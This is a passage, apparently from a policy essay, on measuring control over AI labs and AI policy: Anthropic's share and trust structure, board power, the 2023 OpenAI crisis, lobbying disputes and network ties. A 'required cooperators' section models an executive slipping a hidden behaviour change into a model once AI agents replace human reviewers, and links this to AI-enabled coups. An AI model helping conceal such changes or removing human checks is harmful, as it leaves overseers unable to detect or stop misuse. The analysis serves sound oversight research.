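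If the founders cannot reach a majority, the votes of the Class F share generally follow the split among Class A holders, provided enough of them vote. Seven founders will always reach a majority unless someone abstains, but if one left, the other six could split three against three. A proposal would then pass with the support of four founders, or of three founders and the Class A holders. If we treat the Class A holders as one block, they would have an index of one seventh, the same as each remaining founder. The founders also own Class A shares, about 3.2% of the class each according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but in an even split the votes from those shares would nearly cancel out.

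If only three founders remained, two of them could direct the Class F share. If there are fewer than three for 90 days, a 450-day period begins, and the company takes the share back when it ends.

The trust's internal voting is harder to measure. In late October it had one empty seat and four trustees, who were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), says the trust's governing agreement was not public earlier that month. Without it, an outsider could not calculate each trustee's power.

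An empty seat on the company's board mattered more. According to loops, one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October, before the listing. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Amodei, breaking ties. Because a casting vote is equivalent to a second vote, Amodei had a Shapley-Shubik index of one third on the six-member board, compared with one seventh on a full board without ties. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but until it did, the other three directors could use Amodei's casting vote to outvote the three it had chosen.

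Control also depends on who can change these rules. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. Employees receive a class of share that votes only on certain matters. If this reading is right, the trust controls the board only as long as the founders and employees don't combine against it. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so an assessment of who controls the company should specify the date it applies to.

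### Control at the other laboratories

Anthropic is unusual in dividing control between two bodies. At Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet, the same people can win an ordinary shareholder vote and choose the board. Benzinga puts Mark Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes at about 60%. Alphabet's annual report for 2024 shows that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held a little over half of the votes.

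| Company | Who controls ordinary shareholder votes | Basis of that control | Who chooses most directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Any four of seven co-founders | One share with 50.1% of the votes | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, on the choice of directors | Right to appoint and remove the whole board | OpenAI Foundation |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | Just over half of the votes | Page and Brin, if they agree |
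| Meta | Zuckerberg | About 60% of the votes | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | Musk | More than 80% of the votes | Musk |

Zuckerberg and Musk both have an index of 1 under majority rule, so Musk's additional votes give him no more power on ordinary matters. But if a decision needed two thirds of the votes, Zuckerberg would need allies and Musk would not. At Alphabet, the result depends on whether Page and Brin count as one voter. Together they have an index of 1, but if they disagree, other shareholders decide.

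Zuckerberg and Musk are also the chief executives of their companies, and either could replace a board that dismissed him.

### Who else has to agree

Political scientists have other ways to study control over the many decisions that never go to a vote of shareholders or legislators. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis counts the actors whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Policy becomes harder to change as their number grows and their preferences move further apart. Adding a veto player whose views always fall between those of the others doesn't make policy harder to change, because any change that satisfies the others will also satisfy that player.

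OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a veto of this kind. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. How much the veto constrains management depends on how far the committee members' views differ from management's. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board (an interlock), and the law professor Ellen Aprill worries that the prospect of profits could sway them. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, which is some evidence of independence.

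The number of veto players can also depend on which procedure a government chooses. A new US statute restricting AI models would normally need the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. The export order of June 2026 did not need Congress's agreement, although a court might have struck it down later.

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, examines whose support keeps a leader in office. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. A leader with a small coalition can reward each member privately. If the selectorate is large, members also have reason to stay loyal, because the leader can easily replace them and a rival who took power might leave them out. The coalition's size divided by the selectorate's,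 W/S, is a rough measure of how secure members' places are.

The chief executive of a laboratory with a seven-member board usually needs a coalition of four directors, a ratio of 4/7. A ratio based on directors would be misleading at Meta, where one shareholder can replace the whole board and is effectively a coalition of one. The coalition for many government posts is also effectively one person. Howard Lutnick, who decided in June which organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos 5, mainly needs the president's support to remain Commerce Secretary.

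In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz measure how far one person has escaped the control of such a coalition. They combine eight indicators of personal rule, coded for each year of each dictatorship. Some cover whether the dictator personally chooses high officials and the members of the ruling party's executive committee, and whether that committee merely approves the dictator's decisions. Others cover whether the dictator controls the security services, has loyalist militias or purges officers without a fair trial.

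The questions about appointments need little change to apply to companies. For example, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. This would count towards personal control if the committee chose all the directors, but the trust elects most of them. It is more useful to list the answers for a laboratory than to give it a score. Scoring it on the original scale would be wrong, because Geddes and her co-authors used data on dictatorships to estimate how the indicators fit together.

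### Four questions for a laboratory

**Who can dismiss the chief executive?** Anthropic's board can dismiss its chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the company's trust cannot do so directly, but the trust can remove the directors it elected and choose others who might. This takes longer and may fail if the new directors disagree with the trustees. OpenAI's Foundation has a similar power over the company's entire board.

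**Who can approve a release?** OpenAI's internal safety group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The independent committee can also halt the release. Anthropic's rules are less clear. Kevin Frazier, an AI law specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement in the company's prospectus to leave the decision on a dangerous model to the board.

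**Who can change a model's instructions?** Corporate charters do little to answer this question. Popular AI notes that Anthropic's executives and staff, not its trustees, decide on individual refusals and content filters. An assessor needs to know who has technical permission to edit the instructions and how many others must review a change. In May 2025 xAI, now part of SpaceX, said that somebody had changed its Grok chatbot's instructions without authorisation, bypassing the usual code review. The chatbot then raised a political topic in unrelated conversations, and for a few hours one person had more control over what it told users than any director did.

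**Who can refuse an order?** Someone has the power to refuse an order if they can say no, keep their job and stop the work. A safety officer who can object lacks this power if a deputy will sign the same form instead. Evidence might include past refusals, what happened to the people who refused, and whether they could take the matter to the board or to outside assessors.

### Required cooperators

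Refusal matters most when a leader cannot easily do without the people who refuse. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence services and senior officials, and company leaders on boards and senior executives. Loyal AI systems could take over much of these people's work. One indicator of a leader's dependence on others is the number of required cooperators, meaning the people whose active cooperation the leader needs to carry out a decision.

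To estimate how many people's cooperation a leader needs, an assessor picks one decision and lists the steps it requires. For each step, the assessor records how many people must take part and how many could do the job. Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model with a hidden change to its behaviour. The executive needs three engineers to train the change into the model, two reviewers, four testers and one person to deploy it, or ten cooperators if nobody does two jobs.

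The number of possible substitutes also matters. If a step needs *k* people and *m* people could do it, then *m* − *k* + 1 of them must refuse to stop it. If three engineers are needed and twenty are qualified, eighteen would have to refuse. If AI systems did most of the training and one engineer were enough, all twenty would have to refuse.

Now suppose AI agents take over the training, review and testing, and the chief executive needs only one person to approve the agents' work and one to deploy the model. The number of people who must cooperate falls from ten to two. The shareholders, directors and company rules stay the same, so every voting index does too. But eight people who would have known about the hidden change, and could have refused to make it or reported it, are no longer involved. AI-enabled coups are a concern because AI could reduce the need for human cooperation in armies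 and security services in the same way.

AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code, but that alone does not show that only a handful of people's cooperation is now needed. People may still have to approve changes, and an AI system might refuse an improper instruction. But a laboratory could also require two people to sign off while one of them approves whatever the system produces. A count of the people whose cooperation is needed should include only those who understand what they are approving and could realistically stop it.

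### OpenAI in November 2023

The best-known test of formal control at an AI company came on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Four of the board's six members voted for the dismissal, which was enough to pass it. The other two members were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The company's investors had no vote, and the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

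A voting index calculated on the morning Sam Altman was fired would have given the four OpenAI directors who removed him, acting together, all the power over his job. Four days later, he was returning as chief executive and most of those directors were leaving the board. Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capital firms and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares, had pressed for his return. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs.

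Counting the people whose cooperation the board needed would have given a better warning, because the board could dismiss one person by a vote but could not run OpenAI without most of the staff. The count would still not have shown how easily the staff could leave together. Twenty engineers with no other job available have much less leverage than twenty with an open offer, so an assessor should also record what the people counted would lose by refusing to cooperate.

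One case cannot show that staff will usually defeat a board. The directors gave little public explanation, and a later independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. Employees might have reacted differently to evidence of a dangerous model. The directors also kept their legal authority throughout, and chose to negotiate when they could have let the staff leave.

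The crisis suggests that depending on more people does not always restrain a leader, since the staff protected the chief executive from the board that was supposed to hold him to account. If AI had been able to do most of their work, the board might not have backed down. Automation strengthens whoever controls the AI systems, which could be a board or the executive it is trying to remove.

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. The two companies' formal rules do differ. If Mowshowitz's reading of the filing is correct, Anthropic's leaders and employees now have a recognised way to prevail over the company's overseers if they act together, whereas such an alliance had no legal standing at OpenAI in 2023.

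Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have put a body able to override investors inside a for-profit business: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's, where the arrangement failed. Jesse Fried, who co-wrote a Harvard Law paper on such bodies, argues that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did not solve the underlying problem.

### Interests, information and pressure

The Shapley-Shubik index treats every order in which voters could join a coalition as equally likely, ignoring their alliances and preferences. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected in 1999 to using such indices for the European Union, because real coalitions depend on what members want. Defenders reply that the indices describe how much power the rules alone would give each voter, which is useful when designing rules that must outlast the present members. Both points seem right, but an assessor who wants to know who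 controls a laboratory today also needs information about preferences.

Shared interests can change how much power each of Anthropic's founders has. If Dario and Daniela Amodei always voted together in Founder LLC, their joint index would be one third, compared with two sevenths if they voted independently. If four founders always agreed, the other three would have no power. The seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so the formal split of one seventh each may be a poor guide to whose view prevails among them. The same caution applies to the trust, because the founders helped choose its first trustees, which may have made disagreement less likely from the start.

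Directors can only use their votes on matters they know about. In a 2026 trial over Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former board members testified that Altman had misled them. Chief executives who decide what the board hears can avoid a vote they would have lost. The voting index would be the same however well informed the board was. Useful evidence includes whether directors can question staff without the chief executive present and whether they receive safety test results directly.

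People without votes can also apply pressure from outside. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary votes, but a warning from Amazon's chief executive to the White House reportedly led to the order that took two Anthropic models off the market.

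## Tracing who prevails in decisions about AI

To find influence like Amazon's, an assessor has to follow particular decisions from start to finish and compare what each party wanted with what happened, because such influence does not appear in a share register or a voting index.

Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) traced who prevailed in decisions in New Haven, Connecticut. According to *Democracy's Power Structure*, he used interviews and public records to identify everyone who took part in decisions about party nominations, urban redevelopment and public education between 1955 and 1959. He then counted whose proposals were adopted and who blocked other people's. As Domhoff summarises the findings, the mayor and his aides started new programmes and then persuaded business, Yale University and the public to support them. Money, expertise and public office were all unequally distributed,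 but no group had all of them, and none prevailed across a range of issues.

Domhoff later restudied the city and disagreed with Dahl, concluding that business leaders and Yale had shaped the redevelopment programme before the mayor took it up. If Domhoff is right, Dahl's method was sound, but he began tracing the decisions too late.

The main alternative at the time was to ask well-informed people to name those who held power. In a study of one Southern city, a researcher gave local leaders a list of forty names and asked which ten they would choose to decide a project for the community. Their answers suggested a pyramid of power with a small group at the top. Dahl objected that the question did not separate taxes, schools and new industry, so nobody could tell whether the same ten people decided all three. Magazine lists of the most influential people in AI have the same weakness.

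Adapted to AI, the decision method has five steps:

1. Choose the decisions by a rule fixed in advance, such as every federal order or statute in a given year that changed who could release, buy or use a frontier model. An assessor without a rule tends to pick the loudest quarrels.
2. Record what each actor wanted before anyone knew the outcome, using documents from the time.
3. Put the events in order. Dahl imagined a company president whose every new policy wins instant obedience, until somebody discovers that the head of sales proposed each one first.
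4. Score the outcome for each actor. One dispute may settle several questions, and each needs its own score.
5. Estimate what would have happened if the actor had done nothing.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The last step is the hardest, and Dahl's 1957 measure of power depends on it. He defined the amount of A's power, *M*, as a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(outcome if A acts) − P(outcome if A does not act)

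Suppose a firm gets its way on 70% of the decisions it tries to influence, but would have got its way on 60% of them without trying. Its measured power is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.1. The 70% success rate alone would overstate the influence of the firm's lobbyists, because most of those decisions would have gone the firm's way without them.

*Power and luck* (2012) sets out the political theorist Brian Barry's names for the two parts. "Luck" is the probability of getting what you want without trying, here 0.6, and "decisiveness" is how much trying raises that probability, here 0.1. A lucky actor may do well for years, but only while other people happen to want the same things.

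*M* can also be negative. Dahl's example was a father who asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, which reliably makes the boy go swimming instead. A company so unpopular that its support causes a bill to fail would have negative power over that bill, at least if it acts openly.

Estimating *M* from records takes more data than AI policy has produced. If a firm lobbied on 100 decisions and did not lobby on 100 comparable ones, with success rates of 70% and 60%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.03 to 0.23, so the lobbying might have achieved nothing. Ruling that out at the same success rates would take roughly 175 decisions of each kind. Even then, the estimate could be biased, because firms do not choose at random when to lobby. If they try hardest when they expect to lose, the comparison will understate their influence.

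Dahl ran into a different problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on votes between 1946 and 1954. They compared the senators in pairs. Walter George outranked William Knowland if bills were more likely to pass with George in favour and Knowland against than the other way round. But nobody had recorded what senators did before each vote, so the researchers had to treat the vote as evidence of which side a senator had worked for. A senator who guessed what the majority would do and joined it would top the ranking without having influenced anyone, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon.

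The rankings also differed by subject. Harry Byrd of Virginia came near the top on taxes and near the bottom on foreign policy. A single ranking of "power over AI" would hide differences like this.

### Five disputes from 2025 and 2026

An assessor cannot calculate *M* for a single dispute, only argue whether *M* was nearer 0 or 1. The evidence is usually what other parties were ready to do, what officials had said earlier, and how the actor had behaved before anyone applied pressure. The disputes in the table are well-known cases, not a sample drawn by a rule, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate.

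| Decision | Positions beforehand | Outcome | Where the evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule limiting chip exports, May 2025 | Nvidia against, Anthropic in favour | Commerce Department rescinded it | Whether Nvidia changed any official's mind |
| Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, July 2025 | OpenAI wanted relief from state laws; Anthropic and many states opposed the ban | Senate removed the ban, 99 to 1 | Which of many opponents mattered |
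| Terms for military use of Claude, from autumn 2025 | Department of War wanted all lawful uses; Anthropic wanted two exceptions | Anthropic kept the exceptions and lost defence work | What other companies would have asked for without the threat |
| Export-control order, June 2026 | Commerce Department against foreign access to two models; Anthropic in favour of release | Anthropic withdrew both, then restored them | Which later concessions were new |
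| Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, June 2026 | AI-funded committees for and against Alex Bores | A choice of candidate, not a decision on AI policy | What the spending changed |

The chip rule is an example of Barry's luck. The Biden administration had planned to limit how many AI chips certain countries could buy without federal approval. Nvidia had publicly attacked the plan since January 2025, while Anthropic supported it. In May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department dropped it and said it would have stifled American innovation, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. A simple count of wins and losses would record a win for Nvidia and a loss for Anthropic, even though a new administration that disliked its predecessor's regulations might well have scrapped the rule anyway.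 Nvidia probably had much less power over the decision than that count suggests, although private conversations could have mattered and left no public record.

The contest over state AI laws shows why a vote is poor evidence of what a legislator wanted. The dispute was about pre-emption, which means federal law overriding state law. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state rules. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the ban, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued against it in the New York Times. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it had plainly lost, so a ranking based on roll calls would count the result as a win for him.

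Anthropic got what it wanted, but so did governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups, and the result would probably have been the same if any one of them had stayed silent. The choice of end date also affects the score. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the side that lost in July had recovered part of its loss by the end of the year.

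### Anthropic and the Department of War

Because Anthropic sued, its dispute with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has the best public record of the five. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) traces the dispute from autumn 2025, when the Department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on its Claude models and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance.

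On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to drop those as well. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), and pointed out that one threat implied the company was a danger to national security and the other that its product was essential to it. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

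If the outcome scored is whether Anthropic dropped its two limits, the Department failed. Anthropic refused under threat and would presumably have refused without one, so the threat's *M* is about 0.

The Department did better at getting frontier models on its own terms. On 1 May it signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, the German broadcaster DW reported. But Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so it could probably have turned to them without punishing anyone. In that case, the designation contributed little to this outcome either, and Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the military could do with AI.

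The designation most clearly affected Anthropic's business. The Department was always free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But only a government order could require thousands of other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. Two courts have since ruled on the limits of that power. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic and that the designation violated the statute Hegseth had cited. In September a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a different statute.

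The two rulings are legally compatible. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court accepted that the first statute required a bad motive and that Anthropic had none, but held that the second did not require one. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Department can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic has asked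 the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the court would probably do so, so any score for this outcome is provisional.

The order of events mattered in the California case. The Department's whole justification was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable risk. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". The judge found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. An assessor who relied on the memorandum alone to judge the Department's motive would have missed this conflict.

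Even a court record can support two accounts of the same incident. According to Steptoe, the appeals court gave weight to two incidents. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. According to the California court, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The court also found that an Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's use in an operation, but that Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection.

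The designation may have had its largest effect on companies that were not parties to either case. The California court found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. If one of the seven companies that signed in May would otherwise have asked for its own limits, the designation changed the terms on which the military gets AI, and its *M* for that outcome is well above 0. The best evidence of such an effect would be drafts of the seven contracts from before and after 27 February.

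### The June order and its terms

The export-control order of June 2026 is easier to score. Persuasion had already failed, so Anthropic would almost certainly have kept both models on sale without the order. The Commerce Department's *M* for that outcome was therefore close to 1.

The concessions Anthropic made to get the models back look smaller given its earlier conduct. According to the California court's order, Anthropic had briefed senior officials on its first Mythos model before announcing it in April, later gave government partners access, and was still in frequent contact with several agencies. Much of the promised cooperation would probably have happened anyway. The new classifier, which blocks more requests, is harder to judge because Anthropic had its own reasons to fix the flaw Amazon had found.

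The order's effect on OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is less certain. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," Sam Altman wrote that month, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. His statement is evidence for the second step of the method because it shows that the company went along with something it disliked. If Altman had praised the arrangement, an outsider would have found it much harder to tell compliance from agreement.

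### What spending can show

Figures on lobbying and campaign spending are easy to find, but they show how much a company spent trying to influence decisions, not whether it succeeded. Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Yet Meta reportedly lobbied for the ban on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed, and the Senate sided with Anthropic. A company may also spend heavily because it is losing, or spend little because officials already share its interests.

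Political committees with ties to the AI industry spent on both sides of the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, held on 23 June 2026. Alex Bores, a candidate and state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier developers. Leading the Future, a committee that opposes strict state regulation, spent against him. Its backers, who include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had committed more than $100 million for races around the country. A committee linked to Public First Action, which favours AI safeguards and received $20 million from Anthropic, spent in support of Bores.

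The nomination alone does not show that the donors who preferred the winner brought it about. Voters had other candidates and many other issues to consider, and the same person might have won if neither committee had spent anything. Two campaigns could also cancel each other out, so that both influence voters but the result shows no effect from either. To estimate the effect of the advertising, a researcher would need something like repeated polls of voters who saw different amounts of it.

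The donors cared about the seat only as a means of influencing laws. Leading the Future's spending might change more minds among legislators elsewhere than among voters in Manhattan. A state senator who has watched a colleague face an expensive campaign may decide not to introduce a similar bill. There would then be no vote for the decision method to record.

### Issues that never come up

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz based their objection to the New Haven study on this kind of agenda control, which they called nondecision-making. Agenda control is a serious problem for the method's first step, because a rule for choosing decisions can only select from those that somebody has made.

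The dispute over Claude had gaps of this kind. The two sides negotiated over a contract, and the Department preferred existing law as the limit. Amodei had complained that the law was out of date, because the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. No contract could have settled whether the government should be allowed to do that. An assessor who scored only the contract dispute would not ask who benefits from leaving the law as it is.

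Crenson (1971), in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, studied inaction by comparing places where an issue arose with places where it did not. His best-known comparison was of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a law on air pollution in 1949. Gary, which depended on one company, U.S. Steel, did not until 1962. Crenson found little sign that U.S. Steel had fought the idea. Its executives tended to agree that the pollution was bad and then do nothing for or against a law. He concluded that the company's reputation for power had been enough to keep others from raising the matter. In data from about fifty American cities, pollution was also less likely to become a public issue where local leaders thought industry was powerful.

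In Dahl's terms, U.S. Steel never acted, so the comparison has to be between a town dominated by one company and a similar town that is not, rather than between a company acting and the same company doing nothing. The town without a dominant company serves as the counterfactual.

A researcher could do the same with the data centres that train frontier models. They would choose counties that have similar data centres and similar complaints about noise, water or electricity bills, but differ in how much of their tax revenue comes from a single company. They would record when each complaint first reached a council agenda or a local newspaper, and what the company did beforehand. If complaints took years longer to appear there in the dependent counties, and the company had done nothing visible to stop them, that would be evidence of power that the decision method cannot detect.

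State laws on frontier AI do not fit Crenson's pattern neatly. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, yet it passed a safety law for frontier developers in September 2025, well before most states. This may be because California resembles East Chicago more than Gary, with several rival developers and a large economy outside AI. Or legislators may take an interest in whatever industry is nearby. Too few states regulated early to distinguish between the two explanations.

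Crenson's comparison also has weaknesses. Any two towns differ in more than their employers. The people of Gary may also have weighed clean air against steel jobs and chosen the jobs, in which case nobody had silenced them.

Others doubted that the idea of a nondecision was needed. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that ordinary analysis of decisions could do everything the idea required, and that the idea confused deliberate, covert control with a general bias built into political institutions. Bachrach and Baratz did not help their case by later defining a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests, a definition broad enough to cover almost any victory in an argument. Debnam's distinction between covert control and institutional bias is still useful. If a committee chair refuses to schedule a bill after a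 call from a company, an investigator can trace the call and treat the refusal as an ordinary decision. But if no legislator ever thought of writing the bill, comparison is the better method because there is nothing to trace.

### Preferences that somebody else has shaped

Steven Lukes admired Crenson's study but saw a further problem. People in Gary might not have complained because they expected to lose, but they might also have come to see smoke as a normal part of life. In that case, there would be no conflict for either Dahl's method or Crenson's comparison to detect.

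To find out what people would have wanted without control, Lukes suggested looking at how they behave when it weakens. He cited low-caste Hindus who converted to religions without a caste system when they had the chance, which suggested that they had not fully accepted their place before. There are few such opportunities to observe people's behavior in the case of AI. A survey taken before people began using chatbots might serve as a baseline, but the news, their jobs and the chatbots' real usefulness would also have changed their opinions.

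Researchers could isolate part of the effect by randomly assigning people to use models that lean towards or against regulating AI, without telling them which, and comparing their opinions some weeks later. The difference would be Dahl's *M* for one narrow outcome, and it would measure how far a developer could shift its users' opinions. To show that a developer had done this, an investigator would also need training instructions or internal messages, which only the company has.

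## Mapping ties of ownership, personnel and funding

The methods described so far treat each company, shareholder or official as a separate actor. Sociologists who study power have often asked whether such actors form a group. A market split equally among five laboratories has an HHI of 2,000, whether or not the laboratories share investors and suppliers or have former employees in the agency that regulates them. If these connections help the laboratories act together, the HHI understates how concentrated power is.

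### Finding the powerful by position or reputation

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills identified the powerful as the people who held the top posts in the largest corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch of the federal government. He argued that they came from similar backgrounds, mixed socially and moved easily between these institutions. An assessor of frontier AI could start with the chief executives and directors of developers, chip makers and cloud companies, and the officials who can restrict a model. Most of the names are in public records, so two assessors should end up with nearly the same list.

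Floyd Hunter's *Community Power Structure* (1953), the study of Atlanta that Dahl criticised, identified powerful people by reputation. Hunter collected about 175 names from local organisations, and fourteen judges who knew the city cut the list to forty. This method can find someone who holds no office, such as an adviser whom a founder always consults.

Pluralists, political scientists who thought that power in America was widely dispersed, objected to both methods. Dahl argued in 1958 that a group's power depends on its potential for unity as well as on the resources its members control, and a list of top posts is no evidence of unity. Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger objected that asking who runs a town assumes that somebody does, and that respondents may name rich or famous people without knowing what those people have done. An assessor can avoid mixing issues by asking about one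 decision at a time, for example who could delay a model's release, but some answers will still be based on gossip.

Ties between the people on a list are at least some evidence of unity, because people who fund or employ one another, or own stakes in one another's companies, have ways to agree on what to do.

### Drawing the network

Network analysis records these ties and measures each actor's position among them:

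1. Decide which people and organisations to include, and why. If the list starts from laboratories and adds only their partners, laboratories will look central whatever the truth.
2. Record every tie over a fixed period: board seats, investments, supply contracts, former jobs and grants. Note the date, direction, amount and source of each.
3. Keep each kind of tie in a separate layer, since a $10 billion investment and a former job are not two units of the same thing.
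4. Calculate how central each organisation is in each layer, and then in all of them together.
5. Check whether organisations with close ties also behave alike.

Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, review the main measures. Degree centrality is the number of an organisation's ties, divided by the largest number it could have:

Degree = ties ÷ (N − 1)

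Betweenness centrality measures brokerage. For every pair of other organisations, we calculate the fraction of the shortest routes between them that pass through the organisation in question. We then add up these fractions and divide by the number of pairs, (N − 1)(N − 2) ÷ 2, where N is the number of organisations in the network.

Suppose a cloud company has ties to three laboratories and to a policy institute. The institute also has ties to a ministry and a university. The ministry has a tie to a defence contractor, and the university to a charitable foundation. For each of these nine organisations, there are 28 pairs among the other eight to check.

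| Organisation | Ties | Degree | Pairs it joins | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 4 | 0.50 | 18 | 0.64 |
| Policy institute | 3 | 0.38 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Ministry | 2 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.25 |
| University | 2 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.25 |
| Each of the other five | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The cloud company has the most ties, but the institute connects the groups. Without the institute, the network would split into a commercial group of four, a government group of two and an academic group of two, and 4 × 2 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 20 pairs would no longer be connected. The institute might have no chips, revenue or legal authority, and so not appear in any table of market shares, but it could still decide which of the laboratories' concerns reach the ministry.

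Betweenness counts only the shortest routes between organisations, but Abeltino and colleagues point out that information and money often take longer ones, and describe variants that count those too. Another measure, eigenvector centrality, gives more weight to ties with well-connected organisations. If an assessor's ranking changes a lot from one measure to another, it probably depends more on the choice of measure than on the organisations.

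### The money trust

The most famous early use of this approach was an investigation of New York's bankers, whom critics called the "money trust". A congressional committee under Arsène Pujo counted the seats that partners and directors of five institutions held on company boards. The five were J. P. Morgan & Co., First National Bank, National City Bank, Bankers Trust and Guaranty Trust. The House of Representatives' *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (1913) gives these totals:

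| Sector | Companies | Directorships | Resources or capitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and trust companies | 34 | 118 | $2.679 billion |
| Insurance | 10 | 30 | $2.293 billion |
| Transport | 32 | 105 | $11.784 billion |
| Producing and trading | 24 | 63 | $3.339 billion |
| Public utilities | 12 | 25 | $2.150 billion |
| Total | 112 | 341 | $22.245 billion |

The $22 billion total overstates the bankers' control because it counts all of a company's assets even if they had only one director on its board. On average, they had about three directors per company. Their actual control varied widely. They had absolute control of the Southern Railway through a voting trust, in which shareholders hand their votes to trustees, but only two seats on the board of Adams Express.

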